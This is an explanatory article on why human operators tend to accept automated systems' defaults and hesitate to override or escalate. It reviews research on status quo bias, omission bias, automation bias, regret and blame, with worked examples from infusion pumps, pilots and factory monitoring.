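# Default effects and the reluctance of human operators to override automated systems and escalate problems

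## What are defaults, overrides and escalations?

A default is the outcome that takes effect if a person does nothing. For example, if a company enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they object, enrolment is the default. People choose an option more often when it is the default, which psychologists and economists call the default effect. This effect matters for safety when a person supervises a machine, because doing nothing then usually lets the machine carry on.

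The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defined automation as a device or system that does, wholly or in part, a job that a human operator used to do. This definition covers both autopilots and programs that score defendants' risk of reoffending. An operator is anyone who supervises such a system and has the power to change what it does, so pilots and judges who are given risk scores are both operators.

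A hospital infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Once a nurse starts it, the default is that it runs until the syringe is empty or somebody stops it. If she pauses the pump or changes its rate, she overrides it. An override is an operator's decision to replace, reverse or stop what the system recommends or does. If she phones the anaesthetist because the dose looks high, she escalates, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority, expertise or resources. Escalation alone leaves the default in place, because the pump keeps delivering the drug while she calls.

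A newer pump might calculate a fresh rate every hour from the patient's readings. Under management by consent, the pump displays the new rate and waits for approval, so the old rate stays if the nurse is in another room. Under management by exception, the pump applies the new rate unless the nurse vetoes it. The software and the nurse could be the same in both cases, but the effect of her absence differs. An approval prompt, which is a request that the operator allow one action before the system carries it out, is management by consent on a small scale.

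### Where a default hides

A default is easiest to recognise when the operator has a veto. Under management by exception, everyone can see that the machine acts unless somebody objects, and the designer has usually chosen that arrangement on purpose.

One kind of default is a pre-filled value. A pump's screen may open with a drug concentration already entered. A nurse in a hurry who presses "confirm" has technically made a choice, but choosing a different value would have taken an extra step. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* lists the settings that staff enter on patient-controlled pumps, where the patient presses a button for each dose: the drug, the size of each dose, the lockout interval (the minimum wait between doses) and an hourly maximum. The same article cites a review of 82,698 children's surgical records in which 0.19% of cases,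 or 155 patients, had a device-related error, mostly from misprogramming. About 63% of those cases involved some adverse outcome, from nausea to inadequate pain relief. These figures don't show how many wrong settings began as a pre-filled value that nobody changed.

A recommended decision is a less obvious kind of default, because nothing takes effect if the person ignores it. If a dosing program displays "2 mg per hour", a doctor still has to write the order. The recommendation becomes a default once departing from it is harder or riskier than following it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper from Delft University of Technology, describes how this happens when an organisation asks operators for an extensive justification whenever they deviate but asks nothing of those who comply. This makes the system's output "the default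 standard" against which people must defend their own judgement. The paper's medical example is NarxCare, a system that guides drug prescribing. Physicians who prescribe outside its recommendations risk being seen as overprescribers and, at worst, losing their licence.

An alarm's silence can also act as a default. A pump may sound an alarm for a blocked line or an empty syringe but be unable to detect that somebody loaded the wrong drug. A nurse who takes silence to mean that all is well has accepted a default without seeing any options. Aviation researchers call the resulting mistake an omission error, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt, although other evidence called for action. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot raises no alert, even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the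 flight plan. The counterpart is a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong prompt.

### Four tendencies that are easy to confuse

The default effect is the difference between how often people end up with an option when it is the default and how often they do when it is not. It doesn't show whether they reasoned well or badly. For example, a nurse who leaves the preset concentration alone may know that the hospital pharmacist chose it with care.

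Status quo bias is the tendency to keep the current or preset option more often than its merits justify. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) defines the status quo alternative as doing nothing or maintaining a current or previous decision. Its experiments gave people a set of options, either on an equal footing or with one of them as the status quo. In some problems the experimenters assigned the status quo, and in others the subject's own first choice became the status quo for a later choice. People stuck with it disproportionately. On the ward, this would be a reluctance to change a rate that has been running since the morning, whoever set it.

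Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define omission bias as preferring harm caused by omissions to equal or lesser harm caused by acts. A nurse shows this bias if she would rather leave a harmful dose running than risk causing the patient a smaller injury by stopping it.

Status quo bias and omission bias can't be told apart on an ordinary pump, because keeping the rate means doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them with scenarios in which change occurs unless someone acts. A pump that halves its rate at midnight unless the nurse presses "hold" would be one such case. Status quo bias favours pressing the button, while omission bias favours leaving it alone. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action, whether or not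 the action preserved the status quo. In a matching task, which required no action, the status quo bias did not appear. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias causes at least part of the observed status quo bias.

If that carries over to operators, it matters a great deal which outcome requires a button press, and less which outcome keeps things as they were. But Baron and Ritov acknowledge articles that question how general omission bias is, some of which suggest that people sometimes have an action bias instead. They also discuss Prentice and Koehler's suggestion that a preference for whatever is normal can be mistaken for omission bias. On a ward where nurses adjust pumps all day, for example, a bias toward the normal would favour adjusting the pump, while omission bias would favour leaving it alone.

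Automation bias means following an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking other available evidence. Unlike the other three, it requires a machine, and it can push people into drastic action. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. A strong omission bias would have protected these pilots, because the error required them to act.

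People sometimes go along with a machine without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. These respondents wanted to protect themselves, so a designer who tried to correct their trust in the software would not address their reason for preferring to use it.

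### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when a nurse leaves a faulty pump running and never checks the patient. In strong automation bias, the operator attends to that evidence but follows the system anyway. For example, a nurse counts the patient's breaths, finds them too slow and suspects an overdose, but then sees a normal reading on the pump's display, decides that the pump must be right and leaves it running.

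In their account, evidence is "accessible" only if the operator could recognise it as contradictory with proper effort and the expertise her role requires. A warning three menus deep is not accessible to a nurse minding twelve pumps. They would not count a mistake made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias, which seems right, since the fault then lies with whoever set the workload.

For the weak form, they cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

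The evidence for the strong form is easier to dispute. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, on their own and with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert dropped an independent assessment and adopted the AI's contradictory figure. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues treat those 38 cases, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

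A reviewer of their paper objected that these experts may simply have been unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to a usually reliable system would be rational. They reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of the operator's self-confidence. They give the example of a hesitant loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but still defers to it about an applicant with a gig worker's irregular income. This example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the output in front of him. Their argument is weaker for the pathologists, because an unsure expert cannot know in advance which switches will help. It seems fairer to judge the habit of switching as a whole, and 38 against 29 is close to even. A fair coin tossed 67 times would give a split at least that lopsided about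 one time in three.

A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better support. Players first judged whether a partner would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who had judged the partner "very likely" to stay out, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% after advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Low confidence is unlikely to explain this result, because these players had already stated a firm view, though findings from a laboratory game may not carry over to a hospital.

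The distinction matters in practice because a remedy that helps one nurse may not help the other. The nurse who never looked needs a reason to look. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in work by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy. The nurse who counted the breaths already has the evidence but gives it too little weight. For her, Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that prompt her to question the machine's authority, such as a signal next to the recommendation that gives reasons against it. They expect these tools to help somewhat with the weak form too, so the two sets of remedies overlap.

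### Why a count of overrides is a poor measure

Whatever the operator was thinking, each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Operator steps in | Operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **System is wrong** | Warranted override | Missed error |
| **System is right** | Needless override | Correct acceptance |

The labels describe outcomes, so they don't always reflect how well the operator acted. If a nurse stops a pump because the patient is breathing slowly, and later learns that the dose was fine, her override counts as needless even though she was right to act. A colleague who never leaves the desk to check is credited with a correct acceptance whenever the pump is right.

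Hospitals and software firms can easily log overrides, but the number of overrides is a poor measure of vigilance because it includes needless overrides and leaves out missed errors. In an invented example, two wards each run 1,000 infusions and record 50 overrides. On ward A, the pumps were wrong 50 times; nurses caught 45 of the errors and stepped in needlessly 5 times. On ward B, the pumps were wrong 100 times; nurses caught 10 of the errors and stepped in needlessly 40 times. Both wards have an override rate of 5%, but nurses stopped 90% of the errors on ward A and 10% on ward B.

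A low override count is just as ambiguous, since zero overrides could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is monitoring it. A high count may reflect algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount or override a system after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Counting how often people deferred to the system has the same flaw. A log of the pathologists' 67 switches would not distinguish the 29 that helped from the 38 that did harm.

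The four outcomes also differ in how much harm they cause. Pausing a pump for a minute to check a dose does little harm, while missing a tenfold overdose may be fatal, so a good nurse on that ward will make many needless overrides. She should be more reluctant when stopping is itself dangerous, as with a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. The override threshold, meaning how probable a system error must seem before the operator steps in, depends on how the harm from a needless override compares with the harm from a missed error.

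Filling in the table requires knowing when the system was wrong. Experimenters know because they planted the errors. A hospital discovers a missed error only if the patient suffers visible harm or someone reviews the records, and when a nurse stops a pump early, it may be impossible to tell what would have happened if it had kept running.

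## How much do defaults change what people choose?

Most studies of defaults in everyday choices only compare how often people end up with each option, so researchers don't need to know which option was right. The early studies found large differences. Later researchers confirmed that differences exist but disagree about how large the typical one is.

### The founding studies

In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 unpaid students, mostly first-year business students. In one problem, some students read that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and chose which of four investments to buy. Others read that the uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that the cost of changing it was insignificant. The share of students who chose municipal bonds was 32% when all the options were new, 47% when the uncle already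 held them, and 21% when he held something else.

These groups were small (the 47% is nine students out of 19), so the pooled result is more informative. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to all their problems:

S = 0.17 + 0.83N

Here N is the share of people who choose an option when no option is the status quo, and S is the share who choose it when it is the status quo. If two options are equally popular, making one the status quo raises its share from 50% to about 59%. The equation can be rearranged as S − N = 0.17(1 − N), which means that about one in six of the people who would have chosen something else stay with the status quo instead. Unpopular options therefore gain the most from being the status quo. The bias was weaker where people had a stronger preference.

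The evidence was less consistent when the status quo was a student's own earlier choice. Students leased aircraft for an imaginary airline in two successive years, with good conditions forecast for one year and bad conditions for the other, and could switch fleets at no cost. In two of the four versions, choosing a fleet in the first year made students more likely to choose it in the second, by a statistically significant margin. The other two versions showed no significant effect, and in one of them the difference was in the opposite direction.

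Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. In 1986, 9,185 Harvard employees were spread across eight health plans. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had dominated at the start of the decade but had since lost ground. Among employees aged 21 to 31, 6.4% of new enrollees chose it, compared with 27.4% of those who had first enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the shares were 24.7% and 50.0%. People would have had to switch plans at about ten times the actual rate to bring long-standing members close to the newcomers' pattern.

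Bias probably doesn't explain all of that gap. Switching to a rival plan could mean giving up a familiar doctor, and new employees had less to lose. When Blue Cross launched a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 of its members switched to it in one year. A practical obstacle is harder to find in the other field study, which looked at a national pension scheme for teachers. Members could change how they split future contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, yet only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so.

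Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of pension enrolment is the best-known case involving real money. They compared employees who joined an American company before and after it began enrolling new staff automatically. According to White's *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 86% of employees participated with automatic enrolment and 50% without it.

In Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 experiment on organ donation, as White reports it, 82% of participants agreed to be donors when donation was the default and 42% when the default was not to donate. Among participants who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Compared with that group, agreement was three percentage points higher when donation was the default and 37 points lower when it was not. In this case, most of the effect came from people who would have agreed to donate if required to choose.

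The other part compared consent rates across countries. Rates were in the high nineties in opt-out countries, where people are donors unless they object, and far lower in opt-in countries. This is much weaker evidence about what people choose. Opt-out countries count people as consenting even if they never thought about the matter, so their rates mostly measure how few people objected.

The two studies' outcomes were pension enrolment and donor registration, but governments ultimately care about lifetime saving and transplants. An employee who joins a pension plan by default may contribute little, save less elsewhere or withdraw the money on changing jobs, so a 36-point rise in enrolment doesn't translate directly into lifetime saving. Registered donors provide organs only if they die in circumstances that allow donation and, in many countries, only if their families agree. Opt-out laws can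 therefore increase registrations much more than transplants.

### Do the original results replicate?

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questionnaire problems. This was worth doing because, by their calculation, the original comparisons had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They registered their plans in advance and recruited 311 Americans online for a first round and 316 for a second. Participants had to answer comprehension questions before choosing, including one about what the status quo was.

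Three of the four problems supported the original finding. The strongest support came from a problem about dividing a road-safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the current allocation as when another option was. The bias also appeared in problems about investments and job offers, though many individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

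The effect mostly failed to appear in the fourth problem, which concerned the colour of a car on order. In the 1988 data, red had risen from 22% under neutral wording to 53% as the status quo, but Xiao and colleagues found no colour that gained consistently across both rounds. They suggest that changing a colour only requires telling the dealer and has a certain result, whereas people asked to leave a job can imagine drawbacks not mentioned in the problem, such as moving house. If they are right, part of what the questionnaires measured was a sensible guess about the trouble of switching, which is often real for an operator.

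### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out arrangements, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Where the outcome was a yes or no, the default changed what an average of 27 in every 100 people chose.

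The effects in the two famous cases are larger than that average. The pension result comes to about 0.80 and the organ donation experiment to about 0.86 when their percentages are converted with the arcsine formula that Jachimowicz and colleagues used. Someone who knows defaults from these two examples will somewhat overestimate the effect of a typical default.

Another caveat is that the 27-point figure compares a default favouring an option with a default against it. A hospital that introduces a default where staff previously had to choose should therefore expect a smaller change. The organ donation experiment shows that the two defaults can contribute unequally to the difference.

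The results varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 comparisons showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Chance differences between samples would explain only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger in consumer choices and seemed smaller in environmental ones. They were also larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Even with all these factors in the model, most of the variation remained unexplained.

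Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested whether the effect of defaults depended on the setting (field or laboratory) or on whether the choice benefited the person choosing or someone else. Neither factor explained any of the variation. This is mildly encouraging for applying the findings to operators, who usually decide on other people's behalf. But with 58 results that varied so widely, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

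### The dispute over publication bias

If journals prefer positive results, small studies that found no effect go unpublished and averages like these are too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this with a method called trim-and-fill, which plots each study's effect against its precision, assumes that the scatter should be symmetrical, and adds imaginary studies until it is. The method added eight studies, all with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to publish another confirmation of a well-known result. A related test found no asymmetry, but they warn that it is unreliable when results vary this much.

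A dispute about nudges in general led to more pessimistic estimates. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without changing their options or financial incentives, and defaults are one kind. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues covered 447 effects of nudges and found an average of d = 0.43. Two replies in the same journal argued that publication bias accounted for most or all of that average effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the corrected estimate by Szászi and colleagues as −0.01.

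The other reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others, and adjusts for the missing ones. The other checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they would if only the ones that found large effects by chance were published, and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The method gives the most weight to the models that best predicted the data.

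They reported results separately for three types of nudge. "Information" nudges change what people are told, "assistance" nudges help them follow through on their intentions, and "structure" nudges change how options are arranged. Defaults are listed under "structure" in a copy of the dataset on R-universe, a site that hosts statistical software and data.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected average (d) | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result from each study |
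|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, within which the true average lies with 95% probability if the models are right.

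The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion about defaults than this table supports. For information nudges, Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that the average effect is zero. The data were about 34 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. For structure nudges that ratio was 1.12, which is almost no evidence either way. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the data were about three times as probable if there was an effect. So after the correction, the average effect of structure nudges could be anywhere from zero to moderate.

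The structure row doesn't isolate defaults either, because it includes other ways of rearranging options. Some studies coded as defaults are also odd. One, by Wansink and van Ittersum, examined how the shape of a glass affects how much people pour and drink. The R-universe copy lists it as a default study with 45 participants and an effect of 1.63. The shape of a glass doesn't select an outcome for anyone who does nothing, although a wide glass may well lead people to pour more.

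Data Colada raised the more basic objection that an average over interventions as different as a pension form and a drinking glass has little meaning. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a reply from Maier's side, noted that many people had raised the same point as soon as the commentaries appeared. The original commentary had partly acknowledged it, as it found real variation in nearly every group and allowed that some nudges might work even where the average was zero.

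The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the optimistic and the corrected averages. An employer who wants to know whether automatic enrolment raises participation should look at studies of automatic enrolment. Publication bias can inflate an average over many small experiments, but it does not easily explain a 36-point difference among the employees of one company. The preregistered replications are also largely protected from it, because Xiao and colleagues committed to an analysis before they saw the data.

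Two other reviews fit the view that defaults are among the stronger nudges and that their strength depends on the setting. In *Nudging*, Beshears and Kosowsky analysed 174 articles and found that nudges which automate part of a decision, as automatic enrolment does, had an average effect 0.193 larger than other nudges. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. Their review covers more than defaults, and it isn't fully independent of Maier's paper because Bartoš is an author of both. But its result is consistent with the weaker default effects that Jachimowicz and colleagues found in environmental choices.

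### A decision closer to an operator's

In a laboratory experiment published in 2010, Fleming, Thomas and Dolan asked participants to judge whether a tennis ball had landed in or out. Unlike a choice on a pension form, each call had a correct answer that the researchers could look up. One of the two answers was the default, which participants accepted by continuing to hold a key. Some calls were easy and others hard.

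People favoured the default when a judgement was hard but not when it was easy, and this made them less accurate. The result is much more relevant to operators than an enrolment rate is, because people were judging evidence with a default in place, and there was a known right answer.

The experimenters explained the pattern with signal detection theory, a standard model of judgements made from noisy evidence. Each ball leaves an impression somewhere on a scale from "clearly out" to "clearly in", and the observer calls everything above some cut-off in. If the default is "in", someone who leans towards it lowers the cut-off, so weaker impressions count as in. A small shift changes many answers on hard calls, because the impressions left by balls that were in and balls that were out overlap a great deal, but almost none on easy calls, where they hardly overlap.

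An invented example shows the size of the difference. Suppose half the balls are in, and an observer's impressions of in balls and of out balls are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two average impressions are six units apart on easy calls and one unit apart on hard calls. An unbiased observer puts the cut-off midway between the averages. Now suppose "in" is the default and the observer lowers the cut-off by half a unit.

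| | Easy calls | Hard calls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that accept the default | 50.3% | 67% |
| Accuracy with an unbiased cut-off | 99.9% | 69% |
| Accuracy with the lowered cut-off | 99.7% | 67% |

The leaning is the same in both columns, but an experimenter would detect it only in the second. Operators who reliably correct a machine's obvious mistakes may therefore lean as much as everyone else, and a test that uses only obvious mistakes wouldn't reveal it.

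The bias toward the default lowers accuracy on hard calls by only two points, but it has a larger effect on which errors the observer makes. When the default is wrong, the biased observer rejects it 50% of the time, compared with 69% for the unbiased one. When the default is right, the biased observer keeps it 84% of the time, compared with 69%. An operator with this bias would therefore miss more errors and make fewer needless overrides. Where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override, the change in overall accuracy badly understates the harm.

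But an observer should ignore the default only if it carries no information, and most automated systems are right more often than wrong. Suppose the default is correct in 75% of the hard calls. The unbiased observer still scores 69%, while the one who leans towards the default now scores 76%. The best cut-off is lower still, more than a full unit below the midpoint, and gives about 78%. The observer who leaned too far towards the default in the first version should therefore lean further in this one. Whether operators favour a default too much depends on how often the system is right.

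### From savers to professionals

We can be fairly confident that when people are unsure, making one outcome the default usually increases the share who end up with it. The questionnaires, the pension records and the line calls all support this, though they involve different people and very different stakes. There is no obvious reason to expect pilots or nurses to be different.

The size of the effect may not carry over from pensions to hospitals. An employee who ignores a pension form may have weak preferences and no deadline, and she will not have to explain her choice, whereas a nurse operating a pump has training, a patient in front of her and a professional duty to notice problems. The bias is weaker among people with strong preferences, which suggests that expertise could protect the nurse where it gives her a firm view. It would help less in ambiguous cases, where an experienced colleague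 is also most likely to disagree with her. A hospital cannot use figures from the savings literature to predict how many overrides it will lose by changing a default, and trials of order screens with practising clinicians are a better guide.

Pension defaults and automated systems also differ in how often people face them. People enrol in a pension once or twice in a career, while an operator may accept a machine's output hundreds of times in a week and see some of the consequences. That experience could teach her when the system is unreliable, but it could equally teach her that checking is a waste of time, because on most days she finds nothing wrong.

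Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that their experiments understated the bias in working life, where habits, past commitments and organisations press people to leave things alone. They did not measure the effect of these pressures, and their students lacked the training and responsibility that might make a professional less biased. Their more convincing observation was that people answering the questionnaires always knew there was a choice to make, whereas at work somebody first has to notice that there is one. People doing the line-call task also always knew they had a choice.

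## Why do people stay with a default?

The line-call experiment showed that people lean towards a default on hard judgements, but it didn't show why. Psychologists and economists have suggested several reasons: people want to save effort, take the default as advice, count any departure from it as a loss, expect to regret a change that goes wrong, and fear blame. To get nurses to correct a pump more often, a hospital needs to know which of these reasons applies. A shorter form would help nurses who dislike paperwork, but not those who expect a reprimand if they are wrong.

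### Effort and implied advice

Keeping a default usually takes less work than changing it. Johnson and Goldstein offered this as one explanation for the results of their organ donation experiment. As *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* summarises their explanation, the work includes the strain of deciding and chores such as finding a mailbox for a reply card.

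The chore of switching can't be the only reason people stay with a default. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students had to mark an answer whichever option they chose, and they still favoured the status quo. Mental effort is harder to rule out, because a student who didn't feel like comparing the options could just mark the status quo.

The line-call task doesn't rule out effort as an explanation either. Rejecting the default took slightly more movement than accepting it by holding down a key, and that small extra effort could have swayed people on the hard calls, where the two answers looked almost equally good.

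People can also take a default as a recommendation. *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* describes shoppers who do this when they guess at a firm's reasons for setting the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations, which fits this account, although the studies they compared differed in many other ways.

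The line calls are better evidence that people do not stay with a default only because they take it as advice. The experimenters varied the default in a balanced design, so it gave no information about where the ball had landed, but people still favoured it. They may have treated it as a hint out of habit, since defaults outside the laboratory often are hints.

### Losses measured from the default

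Loss aversion means that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on the reference point people compare it with. *Nudging to donate organs* gives the example of Bob, who values keeping his organs after death more highly when the law lets him keep them by default than when it presumes he is a donor. If the difference is large enough, Bob will stay with the default under either law, even after weighing up his options.

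When losses weigh more than gains, people can stay with whichever option they already have, even if switching would leave them better off. Suppose losses count double, and that by switching from option A to option B, Bob would gain 10 in one respect and lose 8 in another. He would be 2 better off, but switching feels like 10 − 16 = −6, so he stays with A. If he had started with B, switching to A would feel like 8 − 20 = −12, so he would stay with B.

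Ritov and Baron's results are hard to explain with a simple version of loss aversion, in which people measure losses from how things stand now. Such people should act to prevent a change, but Ritov and Baron's subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change. Loss aversion can explain this only if the reference point is whatever will happen if the person does nothing. For a nurse whose pump is about to halve its rate, that would be the halved rate. The designer who chose the default would then also have chosen what the nurse experiences as a loss.

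This rescue makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can move its reference point to fit each result. David Gal went further in a 2006 paper, arguing that inertia could explain much of what researchers had attributed to loss aversion.

### Regret after a change

*A regret-induced status quo bias* (2011), a follow-up to the line-call experiment by the same team, examined regret. This time the players learned after every call whether they had got it right. According to a summary for clinicians by NEJM, the 17 young adults earned money for correct answers. They pressed one key for "in" and another for "out", then kept a finger on the chosen key until the next ball. The status quo was therefore each player's previous answer, and players repeated it more often than they changed it.

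Players felt more regret after wrongly changing their answer than after wrongly repeating it. Brain scans showed a matching difference in activity in the anterior insula and medial prefrontal cortex. A similar pattern of activity then predicted that the player would stick with the status quo on the next ball.

This design isolates regret better than a questionnaire, because the two kinds of error were equally wrong and nobody else was there to assign blame. But the sample was only 17 people, and the experimenters measured regret without manipulating it. The brain activity might have reflected surprise at the error, which could also make someone more cautious on the next trial. In *Insula and Striatum Mediate the Default Bias*, Yu, Mobbs and colleagues (2010) found something similar in a gambling task. People tended to choose the default card and reacted more emotionally to the outcome if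 they had switched away from it.

In *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023) combined 59 estimates from 13 papers. People who kept the status quo felt less regret than people who changed it, by 0.45 on a scale much like Cohen's d. The effect was unclear for people who did nothing, whether or not that preserved the status quo.

That finding fits poorly with Ritov and Baron's conclusion that inaction matters more than the status quo. However, Ritov and Baron mainly asked what people preferred, while Han and colleagues looked only at regret after a decision. People may avoid acting for some reason other than regret. Thirteen papers are also too few to settle the matter.

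Regret can also push people away from a default. Han and colleagues found that people felt more regret when they kept an option that had already turned out badly once. In an experiment reported in *Once bitten, twice shy* (2015), nearly half of the participants who felt regret rejected an option they had recognised as the best and took a worse one. A nurse who stopped a pump that was working properly yesterday may hesitate to stop one today, while a colleague who left a faulty pump running may stop several that are working properly. If regret were the main reason operators stay with defaults, they would switch between overriding and not overriding after bad outcomes, so their record of overrides would depend heavily on what had recently gone wrong.

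### Omission bias and its reversals

The best-known evidence for omission bias is Ritov and Baron's 1990 study *Reluctance to vaccinate*. Its subjects considered a vaccine that would protect a child from a deadly disease but could also kill the child. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept the vaccine whenever it is less deadly than the disease. Many subjects were reluctant to vaccinate even when the disease was more likely to kill the child.

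Connolly and Reb challenged this result in 2003. Most of their participants were willing to vaccinate, and explained that they wanted to avoid regretting a decision not to. Connolly and Reb attributed the earlier result partly to the question format, in which people filled in the highest risk they would accept. They thought this confused some people and led others to give extreme answers.

The evidence about moral judgement is less contested. In a 1991 scenario by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants to harm his opponent, who he knows is allergic to an ingredient in a dish. In one version he recommends the dish, and in the other he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Most people thought recommending it was worse. A 2021 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found an overall bias against harmful acts compared with harmful omissions, which was stronger in judgements of morality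 and blame than in decisions. So people may condemn a colleague's harmful action more readily than they avoid acting harmfully themselves.

The bias can reverse where people expect action. Football goalkeepers facing a penalty nearly always dive, although Bar-Eli and colleagues calculated in 2007 that they would do better to stay in the centre. Because diving is the norm, a goal conceded while standing still looks like a failure to try. People similarly expect a control-room crew that has just missed a failure to act at the next alarm, so the crew may shut down a machine that is working normally.

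### A personal cost for disagreeing with the system

An operator can fear blame from other people even if she would have no regrets herself. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this fear. In the model, a decision-maker has some evidence of her own, sees a recommendation, and chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In a factory, the safe action might be to stop a machine that could be failing, and the risky one to let it run.

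Suppose that a needless stop causes a loss of 1, a missed failure causes a loss of 9, and correct decisions cause no loss. If the probability of failure is p, continuing has an expected loss of 9p and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so the correct override threshold is 10%, and the operator should stop whenever p is higher.

In the model, a recommendation affects the decision in two ways. First, it gives the operator information. Suppose a strange noise makes her think there is a 40% chance of failure, but the system recommends continuing, which it does 80% of the time when the machine is sound and 30% of the time when it is failing. Out of 100 times she hears such a noise, the system would recommend continuing in 48 of the 60 sound cases and 12 of the 40 failing ones. The machine is failing in 12 of those 60 recommendations to continue,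 so the probability of failure is now 20%, and she is right to become less suspicious.

The other effect is on what her mistakes cost her personally. Suppose that if she stops the machine against the system's advice and it turns out to be sound, she suffers an extra cost of 2, perhaps in the form of an awkward meeting with her manager. To her, a needless stop now costs 3. She is indifferent when 9p = 3(1 − p), so her threshold becomes:

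(1 + 2)/(1 + 9 + 2) = 25%

| Probability of failure | Expected loss from continuing | Expected loss from stopping | Loss from stopping, as she feels it | Better action | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.85 | Continue | Continue |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 | Stop | Continue |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.10 | Stop | Stop |

At 20%, continuing costs the factory 1 more on average than stopping, but she continues because 1.80 is less than 2.40. The personal cost changes her decision only between 10% and 25%. Over that range, the average cost of her mistake to the factory rises from almost nothing to about 1.5. Her beliefs about the machine are correct throughout, so teaching her more about the system's accuracy wouldn't help.

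The operator can also face a personal penalty for the opposite mistake. If the system recommends stopping and she would suffer an extra 10 for a failure after continuing, her threshold for stopping drops to 1/(1 + 9 + 10) = 5% and she stops too often. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that institutions punish this kind of mistake more. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test rarely faces a lawsuit, and when a judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Factories may instead punish unnecessary stops more, because everyone notices when the production line stops, while a prevented failure leaves little trace.

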